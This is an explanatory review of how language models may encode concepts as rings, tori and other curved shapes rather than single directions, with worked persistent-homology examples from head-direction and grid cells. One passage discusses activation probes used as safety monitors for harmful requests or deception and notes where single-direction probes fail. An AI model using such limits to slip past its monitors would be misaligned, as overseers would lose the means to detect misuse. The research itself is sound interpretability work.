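# Detecting circular and other nonlinear concept geometry in language model activations

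## Concepts as directions and concepts as curved shapes

Interpretability research studies how language models encode concepts in their activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Most interpretability tools are based on the assumption that each concept has its own direction, and that moving the activations in that direction strengthens the concept. This works well for many concepts, but not all. Several language models arrange the days of the week in order around a ring, with Sunday next to Monday, and no single direction can follow a ring. Neuroscientists had already found rings in brain recordings using persistent homology, a topological method that counts the holes in a cloud of points.

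### Activations and the tools for reading them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. In the sentence "The clinic opens on Tuesday", the token "Tuesday" has one activation at layer 8. If that activation has 4,096 numbers, it is a point in 4,096-dimensional space. The weekday tokens from a few thousand sentences form a cloud of such points.

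Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer researchers usually study the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a running sum. The vector for "Tuesday" starts as a fixed embedding of the word, and each layer reads from it through a linear map and adds its output. The vector has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. No single coordinate is special, because an engineer could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get the same behaviour. This is one reason researchers look for directions, which mix many coordinates. A ring of vectors would also keep its shape under such a rotation.

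A linear probe is the simplest way to read a property off an activation x. It computes a weighted sum w·x + b and compares the result with a threshold. It learns the weights from examples with labels such as "Tuesday" and "some other day". In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained probes on the residual streams of 25 models to predict a word's grammatical form (past tense, plural) and its dictionary root. For English, linear probes got the grammatical form right 90 to 100% of the time at nearly every depth. Probes for the root also scored well in early layers, but identical control probes trained on random labels did about as well, so much of that accuracy was probably memorisation.

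Even a probe that passes the control shows only that the information is present in the activations. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) place a successful probe near the bottom of a scale of evidence, where claims near the top need an intervention and a measured change in behaviour.

Steering is the standard intervention. To push a model from Tuesday towards Friday, a researcher subtracts the average Tuesday activation from the average Friday activation and adds the difference to the model's activations as it runs. Li and Subramani did this with grammatical forms, such as moving "jumped" towards its "-ing" form, and moderate pushes worked in most of the models they tested. But they measured success with their own linear probe rather than the words the model went on to produce, so their result is weaker evidence that the model uses these directions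 than steering experiments usually provide.

Two other tools work without labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions along which a cloud varies most, so the weekday cloud can be plotted along its top two or three. However, directions with large variance may not be meaningful. Li and Subramani found that very few components cover almost all the variance in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. This concentration coincides with a few unusually large coordinates, which reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but stay around 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

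A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions, usually far more than the activation has coordinates, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used one in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) to extract interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. For our clinic sentence, the sum might include entries for Tuesday, weekdays in general and opening hours.

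### The linear representation hypothesis

The assumption behind these tools has two parts. Each concept i has one direction wᵢ, and an activation is a sparse sum of such directions:

x = b + α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + … + αₘwₘ

Here αᵢ is the strength of concept i, b is a constant offset, and nearly all the αᵢ are zero on any one token. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which popularised the hypothesis, adds that only the step from concepts to activation is linear. Before that step, the model may need any amount of nonlinear computation to work out that a token refers to a Tuesday.

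The formula explains why steering should work. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) points out that adding a vector δ₁w₁ + δ₂w₂ + … to x changes each strength αᵢ to αᵢ + δᵢ. The formula also explains why probes should work. If the directions have length one, the dot product of wᵢ with x − b equals αᵢ plus an error term, the sum of αⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ) over the other active concepts. This error is small if few concepts are active and their directions are nearly perpendicular. A space of d dimensions has room for only d exactly perpendicular directions but vastly more nearly perpendicular ones, so a model could store more concepts than its activations have dimensions.

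In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish linear representation (the activation is a sum of concept directions) from linear accessibility (a weighted sum of the activation's entries recovers each concept's strength), and prove that the first does not guarantee the second. Let m be the number of concepts and k the number active at once. With a nonlinear decoder, a width of order k log(m/k) is enough. With linear probes, a width of order k² log m is enough, and they prove a lower bound of order (k²/log k) log(m/k). Doubling the number of active concepts therefore roughly doubles the width needed with a nonlinear decoder and nearly quadruples the width needed with linear probes. Garg and colleagues point out that SAEs assume both properties.

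Whether the linear representation hypothesis holds up depends on the version. Known counterexamples refute the strong version, which holds that all concepts are directions. The weak version holds only that some are, and almost nothing could refute it, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of those concepts. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers using the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. A substantial share of these papers invoke the hypothesis mainly to justify a linear method. Lee and colleagues want every claim to name the model, the layer, the concept and the data.

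The best illustration is a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black discs from white ones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, but the same kind of probe reached 99% when trained to distinguish "my" discs from "your" discs.

### Three meanings of "nonlinear"

Researchers who call a concept nonlinear may mean that it needs more than one dimension, that its activations lie on a curve, or that no linear map can recover it from the activations. These are separate properties, and confusing them causes a good deal of misunderstanding.

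Latitude and longitude are two roughly independent numbers, each with its own direction, so the pair fits the one-direction picture. A weekday's place on a ring also takes two numbers, its horizontal and vertical positions, but these depend on each other, because at the far right of the ring the vertical position has to be zero. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Liao and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together.

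Curvature concerns where the points sit within their space. A ring in a plane has the formula

x(θ) = c + r(u cos θ + v sin θ)

with centre c, radius r, and two perpendicular unit vectors u and v that span the plane. The plane is flat and the ring inside it is curved. Averages show the difference. On an evenly spaced ring of seven days, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday points the right way, between Tuesday and Wednesday, but it lies at only 22% of the radius. Straight-line steering from one day to the other cuts through the hollow middle, where no weekday activations lie.

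Neither property prevents a linear map from recovering the day from the ring. Two weighted sums, one along u and one along v, give cos θ and sin θ, which together identify the day. Engels and colleagues fitted such a map by least squares, with θ = 2π × day/7. A single direction is enough to pick out one day. On a perfect ring of radius one, the direction pointing at Tuesday gives Tuesday a score of 1, Monday and Wednesday 0.62, Sunday and Thursday −0.22, and Friday and Saturday −0.90, so any threshold between 0.62 and 1 isolates Tuesday. But one weighted sum cannot give the day's number from 1 to 7, because the sum rises and falls around the ring while the day's number only rises. The best linear fit to the day's number captures about two thirds of its variance.

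Information can be linearly unreadable even when no curves are involved. Suppose one coordinate h stores two rarely active concepts, one pushing it up by a and the other pushing it down by b, so that h = a − b. Both concepts have directions along the same straight line. Yet no multiple of h recovers a, because every such multiple also changes with b. Shi and colleagues report that any linear decoder leaves at least half the variance unexplained. A decoder that keeps only the positive part of h recovers a almost perfectly, as long as the two concepts seldom occur together.

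Trained networks can do something similar. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 hidden units, stored each position's symbol at a different scale, like the layers of an onion, so any one direction passes through several layers. In these networks, swapping a symbol by replacing a linear subspace never worked, but a swap that used the right scale worked 83 to 87% of the time. Networks with 1,024 units stored each position in a separate linear subspace. These are not language models, and the small hidden state seems to have mattered a lot.

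The evidence from language models is thinner. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) covers 72 combinations of model and task. In ten of them, steering produced the right answer even though the logit lens, which applies the model's own output matrix directly to a middle-layer activation, could not decode it. A small nonlinear decoder could decode the answer in five of the ten. A newly trained linear probe might have decoded it too, so this does not show that no linear map would work. The result also fits poorly with *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), which treats a large gap between a nonlinear decoder and the logit lens as a sign that steering will probably fail. Nonlinear decoders also need controls. Without a random-label check, the decoder in *Steerable but Not Decodable* would have wrongly passed the object-colour task on all six models.

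A ring in a plane is curved and needs two dimensions, but it is still linearly readable. In their first draft, Engels and colleagues used "not linear" for features that were not one-dimensional. After discussion of that draft, they used "linear" for anything inside a low-dimensional flat subspace and changed the published title to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah had similarly argued that a representation is linear if different features combine by addition and a feature grows stronger by scaling, whatever the features' dimension. Olah writes that most existing methods could adapt to multidimensional features, but that researchers would have to start again if addition and scaling failed.

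### Open curves, rings and tori

These curved shapes are manifolds, meaning that a small enough piece of one looks like a piece of a line or a plane. They differ in how many coordinates locate a point and whether those coordinates wrap around. An open curve has one coordinate and two ends, and could represent a person's age. A ring has one angle and no ends, and could represent the days of the week. Cutting the ring between Sunday and Monday would turn it into an open curve with the same seven days in the same order. A torus, the surface of a doughnut, has two independent angles. If a model represented the hour of the day on a second ring, independent of the weekday, phrases like "Tuesday at three" would fall on a torus.

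A curved shape can take up more dimensions than the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. One angle locates a point on a ring, but the ring takes up at least two dimensions, and two rings in perpendicular planes make a torus in four dimensions. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, include such shapes in the sparse sum of directions by adding a few terms, each a point on its own low-dimensional manifold. They also trained a small network to add numbers modulo 53 while copying eight unrelated values. Its activations for the addition used two circles, with 99.5% of their variance in four dimensions. An SAE with 28 directions used 22 of them to tile the resulting torus and six for everything else, so someone reading the directions one at a time would see 22 separate features instead of one surface.

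A ring can also twist through many more than two dimensions. Olah warns against assuming that everything outside the first few principal components is noise, since the smaller components may preserve the distances between neighbouring points. A twisted ring can look like a tangle or a figure of eight when projected onto two axes, but it is still a single loop in the full space. Persistent homology counts loops however the curve bends. It recovered a ring from recordings of head-direction cells, the neurons that track which way an animal faces. It is much less clear whether the method can do the same in a language model when nobody has named the concept beforehand.

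The distinction between directions and curved shapes matters in practice for safety monitors, which read activations to flag harmful requests or deception. Single-direction monitors are common, but other designs exist. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic linear probe, which averages w·x over all the tokens of a prompt and raises a flag if the score passes a threshold. The paper also tests several nonlinear designs, and the work informed the probes that Google DeepMind runs on Gemini. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) describes Anthropic's safeguards as combining linear probes with separate classifiers. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) replaces "the usual linear readout" with a small recurrent network.

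Olah's argument suggests that a monitor built on one direction may lose little when the concept it is meant to detect is spread along a curve. Each point on the curve has its own direction from the origin, and a probe for one property fixed in advance can use that direction, as the Tuesday probe does. But no straight line in the plane of the ring separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days.

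## The ring in head-direction cells and how persistent homology finds it

Head-direction cells are neurons that fire when an animal's head points in a particular direction. One cell fires rapidly whenever a mouse faces north, wherever the mouse is standing, and is nearly silent when it faces south. Another does the same for south-east. Because head direction is an angle, the joint activity of the cells should form a ring. Researchers can film the mouse from above to check whether positions on that ring match its actual heading, which makes these cells a good simple test of persistent homology.

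### Why the activity should form a ring

Suppose an electrode array records 22 neurons at once in a mouse. Their firing rates at one moment define a point in 22-dimensional space, just as a token's activation is a point in residual-stream space. When the mouse turns its head through a full circle, each cell's rate rises and falls and returns to its starting value, so the point traces a closed loop.

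Ring attractor models, reviewed in *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation* (Chen, Hua and colleagues, 2026), explain how a brain circuit could produce such a loop by itself. The models arrange cells in a circle by preferred direction. This circle describes which cells connect to which, and the cells need not sit in a circle in the brain. Each cell excites its neighbours and inhibits cells further round, so activity settles into a single bump. Because the wiring is the same all the way round, the bump is equally stable at every position, and the network has a continuous ring of stable states, one for each heading. Signals about head turns move the bump, and signals from landmarks correct errors in its position. If noise pushes the activity away from the ring of stable states, the network brings it back.

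Finding a ring in an awake mouse is only weak evidence for the ring attractor model, because any set of cells tuned to head direction would trace a loop as the mouse looks around, however the cells are wired. A ring attractor should also keep its ring when the brain gets no outside information about direction, for instance during sleep. Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, argue that neuroscientists can now rigorously claim that the brain builds and uses networks of this kind.

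### From firing rates to a barcode

Persistent homology starts from a cloud of points. Neurons fire in brief spikes, so researchers usually smooth each cell's spikes into a firing rate and sample all the rates at regular intervals. The rates at each sampled time form one point. Researchers then compute the distance between every pair of points. The rest of the method uses only those distances, so rotating the whole cloud doesn't change the result.

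The next step builds a shape from the distances so that we can count its holes. For a chosen scale ε, we join two points with an edge if they are at most ε apart. We then fill in every triangle whose three edges are present, and likewise every group of four or more points that are all joined to each other. The result is the Vietoris–Rips complex at scale ε. Joining points at most ε apart is the same as growing a ball of radius ε/2 around each point and connecting the points whose balls touch or overlap.

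Nobody knows the right ε in advance, so the algorithm runs through all of them. At ε = 0 every point is a separate piece. As ε grows, edges connect the pieces, and at some scale a chain of edges may close into a loop that the triangles do not fill. A hole is born at this scale and dies at the larger scale where triangles fill it. Each hole gets one bar in the barcode, running from birth to death. A well-sampled ring should give one long H1 bar, a single H0 bar that outlasts all the others, and no long H2 bar. A straight line or a filled disc gives no long H1 bar.

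Theorems support the trust in long bars. As Adamaszek and Adams recall in *The Vietoris-Rips complexes of a circle* (2015), the complex built on a dense enough sample of a closed manifold has the same holes as the manifold, provided the scale is small enough. Their own result covers larger scales. For a full circle, the loop survives until ε reaches a third of the circumference. The complex then takes on the shape of higher-dimensional spheres, one after another, before everything fills in. Finite samples can also produce misleading bars. For example, six evenly spaced points on a circle form a hollow octahedron at some scales, which produces an H2 bar even though a circle encloses no cavity.

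Noise also produces holes, mostly short-lived ones, so the analyst has to decide how long a bar must be to count as signal. Blumberg, Carrière and colleagues (2024), in *Subsampling, Aligning, and Averaging to Find Circular Coordinates in Recurrent Time Series*, mention a common rule of thumb that compares the scale of the bar with the typical distance from a point to its third-nearest neighbour. Perea (2018), in *Sparse Circular Coordinates via Principal Z-Bundles*, requires the death scale to be more than twice the birth scale, but does so to extend an angle to new points rather than to test for significance.

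A null test is better than either rule, because it measures how long the bars get in comparable data with no ring. Asumbisa, Peyrache and Trenholm (2022), in *Flexible cue anchoring strategies enable stable head direction coding*, randomly shifted each cell's spike counts in time. This preserves each cell's bursts and pauses, but the cells no longer rise and fall together, so any ring in their joint activity should disappear. They put the shifted data through the same steps as the real data and compared the longest H1 bars. Repeating every step matters because smoothing or dimension reduction might create loops of its own.

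### Seven points on a circle

The whole calculation fits on a page for seven points evenly spaced around a circle of radius one. There are 21 pairs of points but only three distances between them. The straight-line distance between two points k steps apart is 2 sin(πk/7), which is 0.87 for neighbours, 1.56 for two steps and 1.95 for three.

| Scale ε | Newly joined pairs | Separate pieces | Loops |
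|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.87 | none | 7 | 0 |
| 0.87 to 1.56 | neighbours | 1 | 1 |
| 1.56 to 1.95 | two steps apart | 1 | 1 |
| 1.95 and above | three steps apart | 1 | 0 |

At a scale of 0.87, the seven edges between neighbours all appear at once and close into a heptagon, starting the loop. At 1.56, seven triangles appear, each on three consecutive points, and form a band around the hole without covering it. At 1.95, every point connects to every other point, all the triangles fill in, and the loop dies. The H1 barcode is a single bar from 0.87 to 1.95. The death scale is 2.25 times the birth scale, which would just pass Perea's requirement, and this ratio stays the same if the ring grows or shrinks.

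The ratio is only 2.25, even for a perfect ring with no noise, because there are so few points. With 100 evenly spaced points, the loop appears at 0.06 and lasts until 1.75, a ratio of about 28. Adding more points pushes the birth towards zero, while the death approaches 1.73, the straight-line distance between two points a third of the way around the ring from each other. With only seven points, a real loop is much harder to distinguish from the loops that noise produces.

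The barcode also cannot distinguish seven isolated states from seven samples of a continuous ring. One network might have only seven possible states, arranged in a regular heptagon, while another can be anywhere on a circle but a researcher recorded it at only seven evenly spaced angles. The distances between points would be the same in both recordings, so the barcodes would be too.

More recordings could distinguish seven isolated states from a continuous ring. Noisy repeats of the isolated states would form seven clumps, which would remain separate pieces in H0 until ε was large enough to bridge the gaps. Samples from all around a ring would fill those gaps, so the pieces would merge and the loop would appear at a smaller ε. This test works only if the network with the continuous ring visits the angles in between during the recording.

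### From a loop to an angle

A barcode shows that there is a loop, but not where each data point lies on it. Persistent cohomology produces the same bars and also gives a cocycle for each H1 bar, which is a set of numbers on the edges of the complex. *Persistent Cohomology and Circular Coordinates* (de Silva, Morozov and Vejdemo-Johansson, 2009) introduced a four-step method for turning a cocycle into an angle for each data point.

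The cocycle comes first. Think of its value α(ab) on the edge from a to b as the number of turns made in moving from a to b. For every filled triangle the values must satisfy

α(ab) + α(bc) = α(ac)

so that two sides of a triangle turn by the same amount as the third. The total around any filled-in region is then zero, and a total other than zero can only come from going around a hole. For the seven points, at a scale where only neighbours connect, one valid cocycle has the value 1 on the edge from the seventh point back to the first and 0 on the other six. A walk around the heptagon adds up to one full turn.

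Software computes barcodes with arithmetic modulo a prime, because persistent cohomology splits cleanly into bars only in number systems where division works. If the prime is 47, the edge values are between 0 and 46. The second step lifts them to ordinary integers by replacing each value with the integer closest to zero that leaves the same remainder when divided by 47, so 46 becomes −1. The triangle rule nearly always still holds afterwards, but when it fails, the lift needs extra work.

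The third step is smoothing. Our integer cocycle puts the entire turn on one edge and gives all seven points the same angle, which is useless as a coordinate. To spread the turn out, choose a number f(a) for every point and replace α with

β(ab) = α(ab) + f(b) − f(a)

The added terms cancel around any closed loop, so the total stays at one turn whatever f is. The method picks the f that minimizes the sum of β(ab)² over all the edges, which is an ordinary least-squares problem. For the seven points, the best f puts 1/7 of a turn on every edge, which reduces the sum of squares from 1 to 1/7. The values of f are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 6/7.

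Finally, each point's angle is f modulo 1, the fractional part of f, multiplied by 2π to give radians. The seven points get evenly spaced angles in the right order, computed only from the distances between them. The angle's starting point and direction are arbitrary.

The last step also removes any effect of where the integer cocycle put its turn. *Density-Robust Spherical Coordinates from Persistent Cohomology* (2026) explains that moving the turn to another edge changes f only by whole numbers, which disappear modulo 1. A different smoothing rule does change the angles, so the spacing of points along the loop depends partly on the researcher's choice of rule, even though the loop itself is a property of the data.

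This distorts the angles when the points are unevenly spaced. A crowded stretch of the ring contains many more edges than a sparse one, so the sum of squares penalises changes in angle there more heavily, and the method squeezes the crowded stretch into a small range of angles. In an extreme case, a single edge bridging a sparse stretch takes up nearly the whole circle. One remedy is to give such edges more weight. Blumberg and colleagues prefer to thin out the crowded regions at random several times, compute angles for each thinned sample, and then align and average the results. They developed this method for recordings from the worm *C. elegans*, whose neural activity repeats as it crawls.

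### Finding head direction without watching the mouse

Rybakken, Baas and Dunn (2018), in *Decoding of neural data using cohomological feature extraction*, applied the full method to recordings from an earlier experiment in which seven mice moved freely in a box. The electrodes were in two brain areas rich in head-direction cells, the anterodorsal nucleus of the thalamus and the postsubiculum. Each recording lasted about 30 to 40 minutes.

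Rybakken and colleagues dropped neurons that fired less than once every 20 seconds, smoothed the firing rates of the rest over about a second, and scaled each neuron's rate to run from 0 to 1. They chose heavy smoothing to remove fast rhythms unrelated to slowly changing variables. Sampling the rates every 25.6 milliseconds gives about 70,000 points per half hour, which they reduced to six dimensions with PCA. They warn that projecting a shape into too few dimensions can make it cross itself, and each crossing can create a loop that was not in the original shape.

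A cloud of 70,000 points has about 2.5 billion pairs, far too many for the next step to handle comfortably, so Rybakken and colleagues thinned the cloud to 100 points. They moved these points step by step towards the densest parts of the cloud, with a weak repulsion to stop them bunching together. They then computed the H1 bars of the 100 points with the program Ripser, using arithmetic modulo 47, and took the longest bar. They built the circular coordinate at a scale 90% of the way along that bar, a choice that had given better angles in practice. The lift to integers worked every time in their data.

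Their first angles were often poor because the points were unevenly spread, so they added edge weights to the least-squares step. They then gave each of the 70,000 original points the angle of its nearest neighbour among the 100. To sharpen the result, they kept only the neurons whose firing depended strongly on this angle and repeated the procedure with a quarter of the smoothing.

None of these steps used the mouse's behaviour. Rybakken and colleagues used the camera footage only at the end, to rotate the decoded angle into line with the measured head direction. The two matched very well. The method found that the cells encode a circular variable and recovered its value from moment to moment. The comparison with the footage then identified that variable as head direction.

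The decoded angle explained the neurons' firing better than the camera's angle did. In the recording they examined most closely, Rybakken and colleagues counted 90 moments, lasting two seconds on average, when the neural activity fitted the decoded angle clearly better. The mouse's internal sense of direction may have been slightly off at those moments, but the cells might also encode something close to head direction, such as gaze, or the camera might have been wrong. The comparison also favours the decoded angle because that angle was computed from the same spikes used to test it.

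The evidence from the barcodes alone is weaker. For some mice the longest bar stood out clearly, but for others Rybakken and colleagues found it hard to separate from the noise. They also did not use shuffled data to test how long a bar could get by chance. Without the camera, the barcodes would have given good reason to believe in the ring for some mice but left it uncertain for others.

Rybakken and colleagues then looked for anything else the cells might encode. They fitted a model that predicted each neuron's spikes from the decoded angle, subtracted the predictions, and ran the procedure again on what remained. They found no further loops, but the remaining activity varied more along one direction than it did in time-shifted data. Activity along this direction rose and fell with the mouse's running speed and with how fast it turned its head, and most neurons followed running speed more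 closely. After they also subtracted the effects of both speeds, the remaining activity looked close to random.

Persistent homology missed the speed signal because speed runs along a line from slow to fast, and a line has no hole. Plain PCA found it. A search for unknown concepts that uses only barcodes will miss every concept that lies on an open curve, however strongly the network represents it.

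### The ring during sleep and without landmarks

A second team analysed only the thalamic cells from the same mice. They fitted a closed curve through the cloud and used the distance along it as the angle, instead of using a cocycle. In one mouse the main loop had a death scale about 2.7 times its birth scale. There was no sign of a torus or anything more complicated. Position on the curve accounted for about 94% of the shared variation between neurons, compared with about 75% for the angle measured by the camera. Little other structure remained in the thalamic cells, whereas cells in the postsubiculum showed extra structure related to head velocity and the animal's state. The postsubiculum may therefore be the source of the leftover speed signal in the combined recordings.

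When the same mice were in REM sleep, the cells' combined activity moved around a ring almost identical to the waking one, although the animals were not looking at anything. *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements* also reports one piece, one loop and no cavities in both brain areas, during waking and REM sleep. As the attractor model predicts, the ring therefore does not depend on the mouse turning its head.

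During non-REM sleep, the long H1 bar disappeared, even though a decoder could still read an angle from the activity except when the cells were nearly silent. The overall level of activity rises and falls in this stage, and at low levels the whole ring shrinks towards a point. Rings of every size together form a cone, and the hole closes at its tip. So a missing H1 bar does not prove that a circular variable is missing, because a second variable that changes the size of the ring can fill in the hole.

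Asumbisa and colleagues tested the ring in awake mice by taking away their landmarks. Blind mice had stable head-direction cells because they could orient themselves by smell. When the researchers rotated the floor of the arena without cleaning it, the cells' preferred directions rotated with it. The researchers then destroyed the smell-sensing neurons in the noses of blind mice, and of sighted mice that they tested in darkness.

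Averaged over a ten-minute recording, the head-direction cells in these animals no longer had any preferred direction. Their joint activity still formed a ring, and the barcodes supported this. When Asumbisa and colleagues looked at one full turn of the head at a time, about 25 seconds on average, each cell was sharply tuned again. The preferred directions of all the cells had been drifting together relative to the room, which left the ring intact.

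A linear probe trained on the camera's measurements would have found very little in those ten-minute recordings, and a researcher relying on it might have concluded that the cells had stopped encoding direction. Persistent homology uses only the relations between the cells, so the drift did not affect it. The ring also persisted in REM sleep and without landmarks, which supports a ring attractor much more strongly than the waking ring alone.

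### What made this case easy

Head direction is a single variable, and in the thalamus it accounts for most of the cells' joint activity. Duszkiewicz, Orhan and colleagues (2024), in *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network*, found that 1,602 of 1,835 excitatory neurons in the postsubiculum, or 87%, were head-direction cells. Distances between points in such a recording mostly reflect differences in heading. If only a few of the neurons encoded heading, the others would dominate the distances and could easily hide the ring.

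The thalamic sessions that allowed good decoding had between 9 and 50 neurons, while a language model activation can have thousands of coordinates. Noise spread over many dimensions is a serious problem for persistent homology. Implementing the steps is no longer an obstacle, because *CANNs* (He, Tuerhong and colleagues, 2026) provides open-source software that computes barcodes, shuffled controls and circular coordinates from recorded spikes. It also handles the two angles of grid cells.

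The mice also produced good data without any instruction. Asumbisa and colleagues found that their mice faced all directions about equally often, so the data covered the whole ring. Coverage was less even for Rybakken and colleagues, who had to correct for points crowded into some parts of the ring. A head turning from north to east passes through every angle in between, so the recordings also include the states between any two headings, whereas text about weekdays has no intermediate values between Tuesday and Wednesday.

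## The torus in grid cells

Grid cells are neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex, a brain area involved in navigation. If we mark every spot where one grid cell fires as a rat wanders around a room, the marks form patches in a regular hexagonal pattern. Grid cells come in groups called modules, whose cells share the same spacing between patches and the same orientation, and differ only in how far the pattern is shifted. The joint activity of a module should lie on a torus, because it takes two angles to describe, compared with one for head-direction cells.

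### Why hexagonal firing needs two angles

If the patches are 60 cm apart, every cell in the module returns to its starting firing rate when the rat walks 60 cm along one of the pattern's axes, because all the patterns repeat over the same distance in the same direction. The joint activity therefore depends only on where the rat is within one tile of the pattern, a rhombus with 60 cm sides. Matching points on opposite sides of the rhombus have the same joint activity, so the sides can be joined. Joining one pair makes a tube, and joining the ends of the tube makes a torus.

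Schøyen, Beshkov and colleagues (2025), in *Hexagons all the way down*, model an ideal grid cell as the sum of three plane waves, which are striped patterns running in different directions. Leaving out constants, the firing rate of cell i at position r is

gᵢ(r) = cos(k₁·(r − sᵢ)) + cos(k₂·(r − sᵢ)) + cos(k₃·(r − sᵢ))

Here sᵢ is the cell's shift, and k₁, k₂ and k₃ are three vectors of equal length, at 120° to each other, that the whole module shares. The vectors add up to zero, so if φ₁ = k₁·r and φ₂ = k₂·r, then k₃·r = −(φ₁ + φ₂), and these two angles determine the rate of every cell. Expanding the cosines shows that every rate is a weighted sum of the same six numbers: the cosine and sine of φ₁, of φ₂ and of φ₁ + φ₂. An ideal module's torus therefore fits in a six-dimensional subspace, however many cells the module has.

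The floor is a flat sheet with no holes, so the torus comes from the way the cells encode position. Head direction, by contrast, is a ring before any neuron encodes it.

The barcode of a torus should have four long bars. One H0 bar shows that the surface is in one piece. Two H1 bars correspond to the two kinds of loop, one along the tube and one around it. One H2 bar corresponds to the cavity inside the tube. The H1 and H2 bars should also overlap, since the loops and the cavity exist together.

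Producing a barcode like this takes more cells than encoding position does. Schøyen and colleagues prove that three ideal cells are enough to give every point in a tile its own activity pattern, but three cells did not produce a torus barcode. Fifteen cells with random shifts did, and six were enough with the best arrangement of shifts. Real cells fire irregularly, so a recording needs more cells.

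### Recording the cells and sorting them into modules

In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) recorded 7,671 neurons in three rats over four sessions, using silicon probes with many recording sites. The rats looked for corn puffs in a square box 1.5 metres wide, ran for chocolate milk on a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel, and slept in a small box with high walls.

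Only 8 to 26% of the neurons in a session were grid cells. To find them, Gardner and colleagues mapped where each neuron fired in the open box, measured how well each map matched shifted copies of itself, and clustered neurons with similar results. This gave six modules of 66 to 189 grid cells each. They excluded cells that also responded to head direction, which would add a third angle and complicate the shape, leaving 65 to 165 cells per module.

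Gardner and colleagues analysed one module at a time. Two modules with different spacings have no common tile, so describing their joint activity can require four angles. They expected that detecting such a shape would require even more cells.

The researchers selected and grouped the grid cells using maps of where the rat was when each cell fired. In the head-direction study, by contrast, Rybakken and colleagues used the camera only to check the finished result. Using persistent homology on the grid cells was therefore a good test of a prediction about neurons already sorted by position, but not an example of finding an unknown variable in a mixed recording.

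### From spikes to four bars

Gardner and colleagues smoothed each cell's spikes over about 50 milliseconds, or 25 for slow-wave sleep, and sampled the firing rates every 50 milliseconds. They dropped moments from the waking sessions when the rat moved slower than 2.5 cm per second. They then kept the 15,000 moments with the highest average firing, or about twelve and a half minutes of activity. After scaling the cells' firing rates to be comparable, they projected the points onto the first six principal components.

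The ideal formula gives six components, and the data supported that number. Components after the sixth showed no grid pattern and were much less related to the rat's position. Gardner and colleagues also computed barcodes with different numbers of components and compared how far the two longest H1 bars stood out from the third. They concluded that they could not firmly demonstrate the torus without reducing the dimensions. Judging a setting by how clearly the expected shape appears somewhat favours that shape, but the independent evidence from position makes six a reasonable choice.

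Gardner and colleagues next thinned the cloud to 1,200 points. They connected each point to its 1,500 nearest neighbours, with strengths that fell off exponentially with distance, then repeatedly picked the point with the strongest connections to the points not yet picked. This favours dense regions and leaves out stray points, which could otherwise fill the holes. They recomputed the connection strengths among the 1,200 points, took negative logarithms to turn them into distances, and gave those distances to Ripser. The barcode therefore reflects distances adjusted for how crowded each neighbourhood is, rather than the raw differences between firing patterns.

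Gardner and colleagues tested the bars against time-shifted data, the same control that Asumbisa and colleagues used for the ring, with 1,000 shuffles. The threshold in each dimension was the length of the longest bar from any shuffle. They still call this a heuristic, since the statistics of barcodes are not well established.

Finally, they computed a circular coordinate from each of the two longest H1 bars, which gave two angles for each moment. When they plotted these angles on the floor of the box, the two angles varied along directions 60° apart, as expected from the rhombus.

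### The same torus on the track and in sleep

In the open box, all six modules had one H0 bar, two H1 bars and one H2 bar that were longer than anything in the shuffled data. *How high is `high'?* (2025) repeats the analysis on about 150 of the cells and gets the same barcode.

This result is not very surprising by itself, because the torus follows almost automatically if the cells of a module have regular hexagonal maps with the same spacing and orientation. The wagon-wheel track was a harder test because its narrow paths distorted the hexagonal maps of individual cells, but the barcode still showed a torus. Gardner and colleagues conclude that the track distorts how the floor maps onto the torus, while the torus itself stays regular.

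Sleep was an even harder test, because a sleeping rat is not moving through any space. Five of the six modules had a torus barcode in REM sleep, and four had one in slow-wave sleep. Module S1, which had only 72 usable cells, failed in both. Module R1 failed only in slow-wave sleep, seemingly because it mixed different kinds of cell. Its 111 cells together gave no torus, but the 69 that fired in bursts did. So a module sorted by spatial maps can still be too mixed for persistent homology to detect a torus.

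Gardner and colleagues also compared two models of each cell's firing, one based on position on the torus and one based on position on the floor. To make the comparison fair, they left the tested cell out when computing the torus position, used angles worked out from a different session, and added noise to match the error in tracking the rat. Torus position explained the firing better in five of six modules, both in the box and on the track. Spikes also carried more information about position on the torus than on the floor in five modules in the box and four on the track. The torus model still has one advantage, because its position is computed from other cells' spikes at the same instant and so also reflects any fluctuations that the cells share.

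The strongest result is that each cell fires at a similar position on the torus across conditions. Between the box and the track, a cell's preferred position moved by 31.5° on average, compared with about 136° when the researchers randomly re-paired the cells. Between waking and sleep, it moved by about 30°. These matching positions show that the cells use the same torus each time, while the barcode shows only that each condition has a torus.

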